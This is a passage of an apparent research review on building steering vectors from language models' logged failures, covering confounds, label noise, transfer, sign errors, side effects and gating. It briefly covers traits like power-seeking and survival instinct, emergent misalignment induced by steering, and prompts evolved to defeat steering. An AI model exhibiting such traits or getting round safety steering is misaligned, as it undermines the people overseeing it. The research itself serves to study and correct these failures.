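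A mean difference from one pair is much weaker. Hao and colleagues tried vectors from a single pair of short descriptions, such as one of seeking control over decisions and one of deferring to humans. These vectors did badly on the multiple-choice questions and degraded the text faster than vectors from many pairs. But the descriptions also looked nothing like the questions, so the number of examples may not be the main reason for the poor results.

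The split-half test doesn't work for optimised vectors. Wang and colleagues trained vectors that let Gemma 3 12B work out what a function with a meaningless codename does from examples of its inputs and outputs. When they trained five times on the same function, changing only the random seed, the resulting vectors had low cosines to one another. A low cosine between two mean differences from the same kind of data is probably due to noise, but optimised vectors can also differ because there are several ways to get the same output. With a single example, the only real test is whether the vector works on other prompts.

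### Stable and still wrong

More examples remove noise but not a confound. Suppose the failures also differ from the good outputs in subject, and this adds to the mean difference a vector as long as the useful part and at right angles to it. With s = 10 as before, measured against the useful part, the results are:

| Examples per set | Cosine with useful direction, no confound | Cosine with useful direction, with confound | Cosine between two separate logs, with confound |
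|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

At 200 examples per set, two independent logs would give nearly identical vectors, and both would be 46 degrees off. Comparing vectors from two halves of a log can't reveal this error, because both halves contain the same confound. Someone with 50 examples per set gains far more from balancing the subjects (0.65 to 0.85) than from adding 150 examples to each set (0.65 to 0.69).

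Variety matters for a similar reason. Failures that come from the same prompt resemble each other, so each new one adds less information. If every prompt supplies m failures whose activations have a correlation of r with one another, n failures are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. A hundred failures from ten prompts, with r = 0.5, are worth about 18. Twenty failures from twenty different prompts would give a slightly better vector and cost much less to check. Subtracting good answers to the same prompts reduces this loss, though it can't supply kinds of failure that those prompts never produce. By the same reasoning, Bas and Novak's 200 examples per behaviour may be worth fewer than they seem, because they came from ten prompts combined with twenty questions.

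A small log can also miss a kind of failure. If one in twenty failures has a particular cause, there is a 21% chance that thirty failures include none with that cause. When such failures do appear, they make up only about a twentieth of the average. Collecting more failures at random doesn't change their share, so a vector meant to correct them needs its own set of those failures.

### Rare failures and wrong labels

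When a model seldom fails, the easiest way to get more failures is to resample the prompts on which it has already failed, but those failures will be similar to each other. Nguyen and colleagues instead built their direction from a moderately pruned model, which both looped and finished often enough, because a lightly pruned model rarely loops and a heavily pruned one rarely finishes. They then used that direction at every level of pruning. In the unpruned 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of coding answers that finished within the limit from 83.7% to as much as 90.0% at moderate steering strengths. For invented references, one might similarly collect failures from a compressed version of the same model, provided that it invents references for the same reasons.

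Random labelling errors do less harm than one might expect. If a share a of the failure set is really good and a share b of the comparison set is really bad, the expected mean difference becomes

(1 − a − b) × the true difference

Labeling errors shorten the difference between the two sets' means without changing its direction, but the noise stays the same size. If a and b are the fractions of mislabeled examples in the two sets, reaching the same cosine takes about 1/(1 − a − b)² times as many examples. With 10% errors in each set, it takes 1.6 times as many.

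Labeling errors increase the number of examples needed much more when failures are rare. Suppose a model invents one reference in a hundred, and an automatic check catches every invented reference but also flags 2% of the real ones. Out of 10,000 references, it flags 100 invented ones and 198 real ones. Two thirds of the failure set is then mislabeled, and making up for this takes almost nine times as many examples.

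These errors are also seldom random. If a registry search mostly misses books that are old, obscure or not in English, those books add a confound. Checking the 298 flagged references by hand would remove both problems and take far less work than checking all 10,000.

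## Does the direction work on new prompts and new kinds of failure?

Even a direction built from plenty of correctly labelled failures may work only on prompts like those in the log. "New prompts" can also mean several things. For a direction built from invented citations in English answers about medieval law, the tests below get roughly harder from top to bottom:

| Test | Example | What changes |
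|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts of the same kind | Other requests for articles on medieval law | The question |
| Reworded or translated prompts | The same requests in Spanish, or under a new system prompt | Wording, language or format |
| Another task, same cause | Requests for court cases that the model can't recall either | The task |
| Another cause, same label | Requests for a source that doesn't exist | The reason for the failure |

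Most of the evidence concerns the first two tests and comes from examples written for the studies. The evidence on causes comes from real failures, but only from two experiments with a simulated robot.

### Forty datasets and a changed prompt

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test, on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them written by a language model, about traits such as accepting correction or believing that no human is watching. For each set, they used 40% of the questions to compute a mean difference at the answer letter, another 10% to choose the layer, and the rest for testing.

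They measured the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for the desired letter and the other letter at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line. The slope is the steerability. For example, if the gap is −2 at a strength of −1, 0 without steering and 1 at a strength of 1, the slope is 1.5. A negative slope means steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

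Even on held-out questions of the same kind, the slope varied widely between questions, and in several datasets it was negative for almost half of them. An average doesn't show this. For example, if 60% of questions have a slope of 2 and 40% have a slope of −1, the mean is still positive, at 0.8.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Steering worked better on some datasets when the desired answer was B, and on others when it was A, even though Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the desired answer. Questions answered with "Yes" or "No" showed a similar bias. Since balancing the data didn't remove these biases, it makes sense to break down the results of a test on logged failures by length, subject and format, even if the log was balanced on all of them.

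For the second kind of test, they added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the trait, either as the system message or at the start of the user's message. In two of the four shifts, they built the vector from plain questions and tested it on questions with an added user instruction. In the other two, they built it from questions whose system message encouraged or discouraged the trait, and tested it on questions whose user message did the opposite.

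Datasets that steered well on the original prompts mostly steered well on the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average after the change, particularly in Qwen, and a few datasets lost far more than others. The rank correlations don't measure the average drop, because they compare only the order of the datasets and would still be 1 if every dataset lost half its effect.

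Vectors also transferred somewhat better between two prompt settings in which the unsteered model behaved alike, but the correlation between the difference in behaviour and the retained effect was only −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. The pattern is still awkward for anyone correcting failures, because the aim is to move the model towards something it doesn't normally do.

### New questions in a new format

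Hao and colleagues tested a larger change in prompts. They built their vectors from the same family of model-written multiple-choice questions, and the vectors worked on held-out questions of that type up to a strength of about 2 in Llama 3 8B and 6 in the 70-billion-parameter version. They then wrote 540 new questions meant to resemble real use, 60 for each of nine traits. In half of them, the model had to choose between two options and explain its choice. The other half were open questions, such as whether leaders in a crisis should centralise decisions or rely on their team.

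Llama 3 70B rated each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the overall score was the product of the two ratings. Steering made no obvious difference in either model on either half. The ratings rose slightly between steering strengths of −2 and 2, which might be a faint signal. Outside that range, the text mostly got worse.

This result is discouraging, but the scoring may make it look a little worse than it is. The score multiplies the trait rating by coherence, so a loss of coherence can hide a real effect on the trait. If steering raises the trait rating by 20% and lowers coherence by 20%, the score falls by 4%. The curves also average over nine traits. On the original questions, the best effect had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across traits, so one or two vectors may have transferred while the average stayed flat.

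In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues repeatedly mutated a prompt and kept the versions that best defeated the steering. Some of the resulting prompts reversed the steered behaviour. Ordinary users are unlikely to write such prompts by accident, but a direction meant to prevent harmful answers would need testing against people who look for them.

### Five languages

Yang and colleagues changed only the language. They built vectors for 50 concepts from English answers, fixed the steering strength on English prompts, and then gave the steered models the same 20 instructions per concept in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A judge model again rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency.

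In Gemma-2-2B, the mean difference raised the concept rating by 0.314 in English and by an average of 0.309 in the other four languages, so the intended effect transferred almost completely. However, steering did more damage in the other languages, lowering relevance by 0.606 (0.265 in English) and fluency by 0.578 (0.260 in English). The overall score rose by 0.101 in those languages, compared with 0.219 in English.

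These results are compatible because the judge rates the concept separately from everything else. An answer in Korean can mention baseball as often as an English one and still be off topic. If its relevance score is zero, the overall score is zero too, however prominent the concept is. A similar problem arises with logged failures, where the aim is to reduce a behavior instead of adding one. A steered model that no longer answers the question also cites nothing, so its low rate of invented citations can be mistaken for an improvement.

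Steering held up better in the larger model, Gemma-2-9B, where the mean-difference direction kept 88% of its overall gain, compared with 46% in the smaller model. The concept gain in Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.457 in English to 0.536 in other languages, but the loss of relevance also grew, from 0.379 to 0.666. Some of the extra loss may come from the steering strength, since the best strength for English may not be the best for Korean.

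The contrast with Hao and colleagues also has a plausible explanation. They built their vectors from the moment when a model reads an answer letter, then tested whether the vectors could change whole paragraphs of its writing. Yang and colleagues built and tested their vectors on free answers, so only the language differed between building and testing. A concept like baseball is also easier to add in any setting than a disposition to seek power, which appears only in a model's choices.

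A vector can still work when the format changes. Cui and Chen built vectors from models' mistakes on multiple-choice bias questions, and these still helped when the models answered in free text. For a log of free-text failures, the safest course is to build the vector from free text too, then test it with every language and system prompt the model will be used with.

### The same cause and a different one

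Lei and colleagues tested transfer with a robot's real failures. In both experiments, they kept the instruction the same and varied how they altered the scene.

The first instruction was to put a bowl on a plate. One scene had a changed background, and the other had its objects moved. The robot usually failed in both because it grasped the bowl inaccurately. Using the direction from the first scene in the second raised the success rate from 62% to 86%.

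The second instruction was the one about alphabet soup, described earlier. The robot tended to pick up butter instead when the objects had moved, and salad dressing when the background had changed. Using the butter direction in the scene with the changed background gave a success rate of 46%. The paper reports no unsteered rate for those runs, but the average unsteered rate over all three sets was 59.3%.

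The researchers suggest that a direction transfers when the reasons for failure are similar. That is plausible, and it is a good reason to avoid broad labels such as "picked the wrong object", which would cover both soup failures. But two cases can't establish it. Each percentage probably rests on 50 runs, a third of the 150 in the main tests. If so, the bowl's 24-point rise is nearly three standard errors and is unlikely to be luck, but the soup's 13-point drop is only about 1.6 and could easily be luck.

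Another possible explanation for the bowl result is that the borrowed direction came from a task with clearer failures. The second scene's own classifier direction did not help, with success at 66.7% compared with 70.0% unsteered over the three sets of runs. That classifier was also poor at detection, with an AUROC of 0.70 on held-out runs, compared with an average of 0.90. Yet the mean difference from the same scene raised success to 85.3%, practically the same as the borrowed direction. So the second scene did have a direction that worked, but training the classifier had not produced it.

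Both cases are harder to interpret because the best sign can differ between scenes. When each scene used its own classifier direction, the two bowl scenes worked best with opposite signs, and so did the two soup scenes. Lei and colleagues don't report which sign or strength they used for the borrowed directions, so the butter direction might have helped if they had reversed it. Trying every direction on every other task would require 210 transfers among their 15 tasks, but even a few dozen would test the explanation properly.

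A text log makes it much easier to test whether a direction works on new kinds of failure. Researchers can sort the failures by cause, build a direction from each group, and test every direction on held-out prompts from every group. For citations, the groups might be obscure sources, sources that don't exist, and real authors attached to invented titles. Testing three directions on three groups gives nine results. If a direction works only on its own group, steering the model will require several directions or a way to tell which cause is present.

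### What predicts success before deployment

Two of the warning signs already discussed are visible in the activations before steering: low agreement among the individual differences, and poor separation of good and bad examples along the mean difference. Braun and colleagues linked both to weaker and less reliable steering. In the six most steerable of their 36 written datasets, steering moved between 9.5% and 22.5% of test questions the wrong way, depending on the prompt format. In the six least steerable, it moved around half the wrong way.

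How well good and bad activations separate depends on the direction along which they are measured. In Braun's least steerable datasets, they overlapped heavily along the mean difference but hardly at all along the weights of a linear classifier. The classifier result means little, because he measured it on the same 1,000 activations he used for training, and a classifier could have separated those under almost any labelling. Projecting held-out examples onto the direction that will be added gives a much more reliable measurement.

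High agreement can also be misleading. When Braun built vectors from prompts that contained an instruction for or against the behaviour, the differences agreed with each other far more. For most datasets, a vector built from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the one built from 500. Yet the vectors from these prompts steered no better than the others. Presumably the differences agreed partly because every pair contained the same contrast between instructions. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing kinds of failure recorded in the same way, but not for choosing how to record them.

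Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a predictor that needs no steering and no training. A model normally converts only its final activation into scores for the next token. Billa applies the same conversion to the activations at earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens, and counts how often the correct answer comes out on top:

A(ℓ) = share of prompts whose correct next token ranks first at layer ℓ

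If the correct answer ranks first on 14 of 20 prompts at some layer, A is 0.7 at that layer. The idea is that a direction can promote an answer only if the model represents that answer at that layer in a form its output step can use.

The prediction worked well on 24 matched concepts, each with two possible answers and about 22 examples per answer. Across five models, the rank correlation between the highest A and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. On Llama 8B, A peaked at 0.70 for continents, and steering raised the probability of the chosen continent by 0.77. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, A stayed below 0.05 and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

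The measure also helps to choose a layer. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, A was zero for factual and word tasks up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect on these tasks, even though a small neural network could recover most of the answers there. In a different model, a refusal direction did work at the middle layer.

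The predictor has two weaknesses for failure logs. First, its correlation with the steering effect fell to 0.18, which could be chance, when Billa compared concepts with different numbers of answers and different prompt formats. A real log is closer to that mixture than to the matched set. Second, the predictor requires a correct answer that is one token long. The steering effect was the rise in that token's probability, so A measures something close to the outcome it predicts. "Don't invent a citation" has no such token, although the first word of an admission that the model doesn't know could perhaps be used.

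Some failures may be hard to steer in any model. Tan and colleagues found that a dataset's steerability in Llama correlated at 0.77 with its steerability in Qwen. Billa's measure, computed on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, predicted steering effects in Llama 8B almost as well as the same measure computed on Llama. Trying a new kind of failure on a small model first could therefore save effort. None of these studies tested whether a predictor can identify which vectors will still work when the task or the cause of the failure changes.

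### When the sign is wrong

A direction can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Building the vector from pairs in which the wrong answer was more probable can cause this, as the section on comparison sets described. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report that such reversals are common. They built mean-difference vectors from 20 contrasting pairs for each of four targets: positive sentiment, honest disagreement, respectful replies and refusal of harmful requests. For three of the four targets, the vector had the wrong sign at most layers.

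They trace much of the unreliability to curvature. Let L(v) be the average negative log-probability of a word that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, when the model runs with steering vector v. For a small change δ to the vector,

L(v + δ) ≈ L(v) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Along some directions H is very large, so a small push changes the output abruptly, and the change differs from one prompt to another. The researchers call these directions sharp.

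Even a small component along a high-curvature direction can greatly increase the curvature along a vector. Suppose the curvature is 1,000 along one axis and 1 along another, and 4% of the vector's squared length lies on the first. The curvature along the vector is then 0.04 × 1,000 + 0.96 × 1, or about 41. Removing the component along the first axis reduces the curvature to 1, while the new vector still has a cosine of 0.98 with the old one.

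In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the sharp part made up 1–5% of the mean difference's squared length. Steering with this part alone favoured the undesired word in 53–100% of cases, depending on the model, target and layer. Removing it improved free-text answers in all 25 combinations tested. This correction is quick to try, since estimating the sharp directions took 12 prompts and about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics card.

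Azizi and colleagues count an input as reversed when the undesired word has the higher probability after steering. An input where the model already preferred the undesired word would therefore count as reversed even if steering had helped a little. Vectors at neighbouring layers also come from the same 20 pairs and resemble each other, so wrong signs at most layers are not independent failures.

Still, nobody should assume the sign. Azizi and colleagues diagnose it by steering with only the part of the vector that lies in the flattest directions, where the effect is small but consistent across prompts. With a failure log there is a simpler check, similar to the one in Tan and colleagues' study. For each held-out prompt with both a good answer and a failure, one computes

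log P(good answer) − log P(failure)

at strengths of −α, 0 and α. The difference should rise from the first to the last on most prompts. With 20 prompts, a useless direction would pass on at least 14 of them about 6% of the time, so a bare majority isn't enough. Because a change in probability may not change the answer, the model also has to write new answers at both signs. It is worth repeating the check for each cause of failure, since a sign that suits one may be wrong for another.

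### Effects that spread too far

A direction can also have too much effect outside the log it was built from. A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as inaccurate health advice, can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can also cause this, without changing the weights.

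This is a particular risk when testing both signs of a vector, because half of those tests push the model towards its failures. Lei and colleagues used the sign that points towards failure in six of the 15 simulated robot tasks and in both physical ones, and success rose in all but one of those tasks. In a language model, a vector that points towards invented citations might also point towards carelessness with facts, or deception more generally. Anyone who deploys such a vector because it scored better on citations should also test the steered model with questions about health, money and other subjects that the log doesn't cover.

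Pushing a model away from a failure can also affect its other behavior. For example, Shapira and colleagues' methods against sycophancy also made models less likely to accept reliable sources. Hao and colleagues looked for wider effects by measuring the probability that a steered Llama 3 8B assigned to the unsteered model's answers. Even at a steering strength of 1, these answers became less probable on almost every topic, including topics unrelated to the steered trait.

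Unintended effects can be helpful. At low strengths, some of Yang and colleagues' concept vectors slightly improved Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the MMLU exam. Reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If the vectors had only disturbed the model, adding and subtracting them should have had similar effects, so the concepts probably overlap with something the model uses to answer exam questions. A reader would not have guessed this from the concepts' names or examples.

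### Which construction transfers best?

The mean difference steered best on written concepts in English. The language test is the only one here that compares how well all three constructions transfer. The table gives the gain in the overall score, which ranges from 0 to 2. "Other" is the average over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | 2B, English | 2B, other | 9B, English | 9B, other |
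|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| SAE feature chosen by AUROC | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Mean difference with shuffled labels | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Prompting | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.98 |

In Gemma-2-9B, the probe's gain was 23% larger in the other languages than in English, while the mean difference's gain was 12% smaller. The mean difference still had the larger gain in the other languages, which matters more to someone choosing a method than the share of the English gain retained. In Gemma-2-2B, the probe lost more than half of an already small gain. The SAE features' gains were so close to those of the shuffled labels that the share they retained means little. Prompting kept almost all of its gain in both models.

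The different kinds of direction can't be compared on the harder tests. Tan et al. and Hao et al. tested mean differences, and Lei et al. describe moving only their classifier directions between scenes. SAE features might transfer better or worse than mean differences. A skewed mix of subjects can change a mean difference but not a feature's vector. However, it could lead someone to choose a feature that represents the subject instead of the failure, and that feature would be useless on any other subject.

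The closest result is Dupre la Tour and Mossing's outrage feature, which ranked first for two models and so may contribute to more than one kind of failure. But they selected it separately for each model, using that model's own answers, so they didn't test whether a feature chosen from one kind of failure corrects another.

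## Which failures does steering correct, and what happens to good answers?

Researchers build a steering vector to move failures towards good outputs, but most studies then add it on every input, including those that the model already handles well. Whether this helps overall depends on how many failures the vector corrects and how many good answers it spoils. Let a be the share of answers that are good without steering, c the share of failures that steering corrects, and d the share of good answers that it spoils. Steering then changes the share of good answers by

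(1 − a)c − ad

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) used this formula to work out when it helps to question a model's answers, and the formula applies equally to steering. If a model invents one reference in a hundred and steering corrects half of the inventions, the benefit disappears once steering spoils about 0.5% of the real references. If steering spoils 5% of them, it corrects 50 of every 10,000 references and spoils 495.

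### Answers that were already right

Im and Li measured this damage on their multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, using only test questions on which Llama 2 7B Chat already preferred the desired answer. Adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 27 percentage points on average and by 53 for survival instinct. The mean difference still scored best over all test questions, so it must have helped a lot where the model had been wrong.

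As they point out, the calculation that favours the mean difference leaves out the effect on examples that are already positive. In the earlier example with two numbers, the failures average (4, 1), the good outputs average (4, 4), and v is (0, 3). Adding v moves a typical failure to (4, 4), but it also moves a typical good output to (4, 7), which is as far from the good average as the failure was.

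The classifier's vector raised the probability of answers that were already right by 8 points on average, though it probably steered the model less strongly than the mean difference did. For accepting correction, the mean difference lowered the probability of such answers by 44 points, which is hard to reconcile with the desired answer's average probability of 86% over the whole test set. Both figures can be true only if the unsteered model preferred the desired answer on at most a third of the questions, or if the two tests used different steering strengths.

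Steering can also change good answers in ways that a score for the target behaviour doesn't measure. Ong and colleagues built directions for about 50 behaviours from contrasting prompts, steered three models along them, and had a judge model rate the answers from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. On average, each direction significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median side effect was 0.20–0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths, while random directions changed ratings by about 0.007. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards admitting uncertainty made answers less thorough. Using such a vector to reduce invented references might therefore also make answers to ordinary questions less thorough.

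### Confident and uncertain errors

Sadeghi and Becker tested which errors steering can turn into an admission of ignorance. They used 4,000 questions from PopQA, a dataset about facts such as who directed a film, and a prompt that allowed the answer "I don't know". Each model gave its most probable answer and then five randomly sampled answers. They called a wrong answer reachable if at least one sample was correct. If no sample was correct, they called the error confident when at least four samples repeated the wrong answer and uncertain when at most two did.

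The "unknown" direction is the average activation on questions with no correct answer among the six, minus the average on questions with at least one. The activations came from the last token of the prompt. The direction was computed on each half of the questions in turn and tested on the other half. The table shows the effect of steering towards "unknown", with the change in abstentions given in percentage points. The random direction had the same side effect on unrelated text.

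| Answer without steering | Outcome | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | Rise in abstentions | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain error, random direction | Rise in abstentions | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident error | Rise in abstentions | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answer | Rise in abstentions | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reachable error | Became correct | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| Reachable error, random direction | Became correct | 6% | 6% | 9% |

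Steering mostly turned uncertain errors into abstentions and left confident errors unchanged. In Llama, about 80 uncertain errors and 13 confident ones became abstentions, but so did 63 correct answers. The trade-off was much better in Gemma, where about 60 uncertain errors and a dozen confident ones became abstentions, along with five correct answers.

Steering corrected few reachable errors, about as many as a random push did. The comparison is rough, because there were only 71 such errors in Llama and about 35 in each of the other models, where a single question is about 3%. Sadeghi and Becker think the right and wrong answers were nearly tied in these cases, so a small push in almost any direction could switch the model from one to the other. Five samples also miss many reachable answers. If the model gives the correct answer 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance that none of the five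 contains it, so some of the uncertain errors were really reachable.

The direction came mostly from abstentions. Among the questions with no correct answer, Llama abstained on 82%, Qwen on 92% and Gemma on 68%. The direction therefore mainly distinguishes between questions the model can answer and questions it abstains on. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test a direction built only from wrong answers, which are what a failure log would supply.

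If the pattern holds for citations, steering would help most when the model invents a different article each time, and hardly at all when it keeps naming the same one. Resampling a logged prompt a few times shows which kind of failure the prompt produces.

### Medical errors on questions the model usually gets right

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) used a model's real errors, and far more of them than most logs contain. Llama-3.1-8B answered 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each, reasoning step by step. Liu then focused on questions the model got right at least six times out of ten. The main vector was the mean difference at the last token between 2,000 wrong answers and 2,000 correct answers to the same questions, so the comparison was well matched.

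Liu tried 29 steering configurations, including mean differences, probe weights, several layers at once and vectors from the end of the prompt. None reliably improved accuracy on new questions. Steering changed 38–56% of the answers in the three configurations that Liu examined in detail, so the failure wasn't simply due to weak steering. In two of them, steering spoiled between 2 and 3.6 right answers for every wrong one it corrected. Removing the direction from the activations corrected 131 answers and spoiled 177, while removing random directions changed accuracy very little on average.

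The main test may have contained few of the failures that the vector was meant to correct. Those failures were occasional wrong answers that Liu collected with fairly high randomness in the model's sampling. The main test used much less randomness, so the model would usually have given its most common answer, which for such questions is the right one. But when Liu repeated the test on 300 questions with the original randomness, steering lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, so the difference in randomness can't explain the whole result. Liu tried only positive strengths, though, and in some of the robot tasks only the opposite sign helped.

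Liu attributes this damage to an overlap between the direction and what the model uses to reason about the question. A shared component made up most of the length of the directions for three kinds of medical error, and adding it cut accuracy by 12.1 points. Steering that varies with the activation might avoid some of this damage. Liu trained a small neural network to move failed activations towards the average correct one while changing correct ones as little as possible. It corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%. This is the only positive steering result on these questions, and it is modest, since another unsteered baseline in the same study scored 68.9%.

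A simpler remedy for this kind of failure is to take the majority answer from ten attempts, which raised accuracy by 7.4 points but used ten times the compute. Liu's probe was also useful without steering. Accuracy was 72.3% on the 60% of answers that the probe rated most likely to be correct, 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

### A vector that stops a model changing its mind

Lee's experiment shows that a steering direction can remove a failure completely without improving the model. After a model answered a multiple-choice question, a simulated user said the answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure. The model sometimes caved, abandoning a right answer, and sometimes corrected a wrong one. To build the direction, Lee used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, and subtracted the average activation where it later caved from the average where it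 kept its answer.

In Qwen3-4B, adding this vector cut caving from 6.1% of right answers to zero and self-correction from 13.8% of wrong answers to 1.5%. Qwen3-4B gets about 66% of such questions right at first, so without steering it would lose about 4.0 points of accuracy by caving and gain about 4.7 by correcting itself. Steering removed nearly all of both the loss and the gain, so accuracy stayed the same.

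The vector apparently made the model less likely to change any answer. This effect can't show up in a log of caving because the log contains no answers that were wrong to begin with. Lee tried to make the vector more selective by removing the part it shared with a similar direction built from wrong answers, but the trade-off was the same. Shapira and colleagues' methods against sycophancy had a similar drawback.

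The other models responded less. In Qwen3-8B, caving fell from 4.8% to 3.2% at best, and random directions of the same length also reduced both caving and correction. In OLMo-2 7B, the vector did no better than a random one.

Most of these steering tests required a final answer with no reasoning, which may have made the trade-off worse. When the unsteered Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and caved on 13.6% of its right ones. A probe trained to predict which wrong answers a model would correct also predicted caving when replies were cut short, but not when they were long. Caving and correction may therefore be easier to separate when a model has room to reason, but Lee didn't test steering with replies that long.

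### Steering only when a probe flags a problem

One way to protect good answers is gating, which means steering only when a detector, such as a probe, predicts a failure. The detector can make one decision for a whole prompt or a new one at every token. *GAPS* (2026) also describes methods that scale the steering strength with a probe's output instead of switching the vector on and off.

A gate has to be very selective when failures are rare. If it flags a share t of the failures and a share f of the good answers, the net change becomes

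(1 − a)tc − afd

In the citation example, steering corrects half of the invented references and spoils 5% of the real ones. Suppose the gate flags 80% of the invented references and 10% of the real ones. Out of 10,000 references, steering then corrects 40 and spoils about 50, so it still does more harm than good. It may spoil even more than that, since good answers that resemble failures are probably easier to spoil than others.

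Sadeghi and Becker gated their "unknown" direction on PopQA with a probe that read the end of each prompt. They set its threshold so that it would flag about a tenth of the correctly answered questions. They also tried a gate that needs no activations, the entropy of the first answer token,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible token. H is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The table gives the rise in abstentions on uncertain errors in percentage points, followed by the number of correct answers lost to abstention.

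| Method | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 44.4 (63 lost) | 30.1 (14 lost) | 18.3 (5 lost) |
| Probe gate | 28.9 (21 lost) | 25.2 (4 lost) | 17.4 (4 lost) |
| Entropy gate | 40.0 (29 lost) | 22.8 (6 lost) | 18.0 (4 lost) |
| No gate, weaker push with the probe gate's losses | 24.9 | 12.2 | 15.0 |

Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance that a gate should keep at least 80% of the gain from ungated steering while losing no more than half as many correct answers. The probe gate met this standard only in Qwen, and the entropy gate would have met it only in Llama. Steering less also protects correct answers, so the last row is a more useful comparison. When both methods lost the same number of correct answers, the probe gate turned more uncertain errors into abstentions than a weaker push did in all three models, but the difference was large only in Qwen.

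Gating helped much less with the pushback problem. Lee's gates predicted whether the first answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81, but they raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 in Qwen3-8B. With perfect predictions, the gains would have been 6.9 and 1.5 points. So the vector could have helped the smaller model much more, but the gates weren't accurate enough. Liu also tried a probe gate on 300 medical questions and found no significant improvement.

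Reasoning errors show the same gap between detecting a failure and correcting it. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) reports that steering corrected some wrong solutions and spoiled some right ones, and adds a gate for that reason. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared steering on every school mathematics problem with steering only on the 12% that a predictor flagged. Steering Llama 3.1 8B to reason for longer raised accuracy by 0.4–0.5 points when applied to every problem and by 0.8 points when applied only to the flagged ones. On 1,319 problems, those gains amount to five or six more right answers and ten more, respectively. Inserting text that started another reasoning step on the flagged problems corrected 26 of 90 wrong solutions and spoiled 14 right ones.

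Gating token by token can protect the quality of the text as well as its accuracy. In the five- to ten-turn conversations in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, adding the honesty or compassion vector at every token made Llama repeat itself more than either gated method did. Adding the compassion vector at every token also made the text less coherent over ten turns, while the gated versions stayed coherent. Llama's honesty threshold also caught many ordinary tokens, so it helps to check how often a gate fires on everyday prompts before using it.

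### Controls for a fair test

A steered answer should first be compared with a new unsteered answer to the same prompt, because a log contains only failed attempts and some of them would succeed on a second try. If a model invents a reference on 30% of its attempts at a prompt, rerunning a logged failure without steering gives a good answer 70% of the time. Sadeghi and Becker avoided crediting steering for these successes by measuring every change against an unsteered rerun.

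The test set also needs prompts that the model already answers well, and more of them than failures. If steering spoils none of n good answers, the true share it spoils could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In the citation example, steering was worthwhile only if it spoiled fewer than 0.5% of the real references, and showing that would take about 600 real references with none spoiled. The prompts should include cases where the opposite behaviour is right, such as a user objecting to a wrong answer that the model ought to correct.

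Steering with a random direction of the same length shows how much of the effect any push of that size would produce. A single random direction can be unusually good or bad, so it is better to average over several, as Liu did with ten. In Qwen3-8B, this control showed that random pushes could also reduce caving.

Equal length doesn't guarantee equal disturbance, however. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at the same value of

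K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) over neutral sentences

where p₀ and p₁ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart they are. For small pushes, K grows with the square of the strength. If one direction has four times the K of another, halving its strength makes them roughly equal. Two directions with the same K can still disturb the actual task differently, so this control doesn't replace testing on good answers.

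A gate that pauses steering at chosen moments should be compared with random pauses, because it may help only by reducing how often the model is steered. *VERS* (2026) steered a model to spend less of its reasoning on doubt and used a probe to pause steering when a useful check seemed about to start. The model reached 86.75% accuracy with this gate and 87.75% with random pauses, so the probe added nothing. Comparing the gate only with constant steering might not have shown this.

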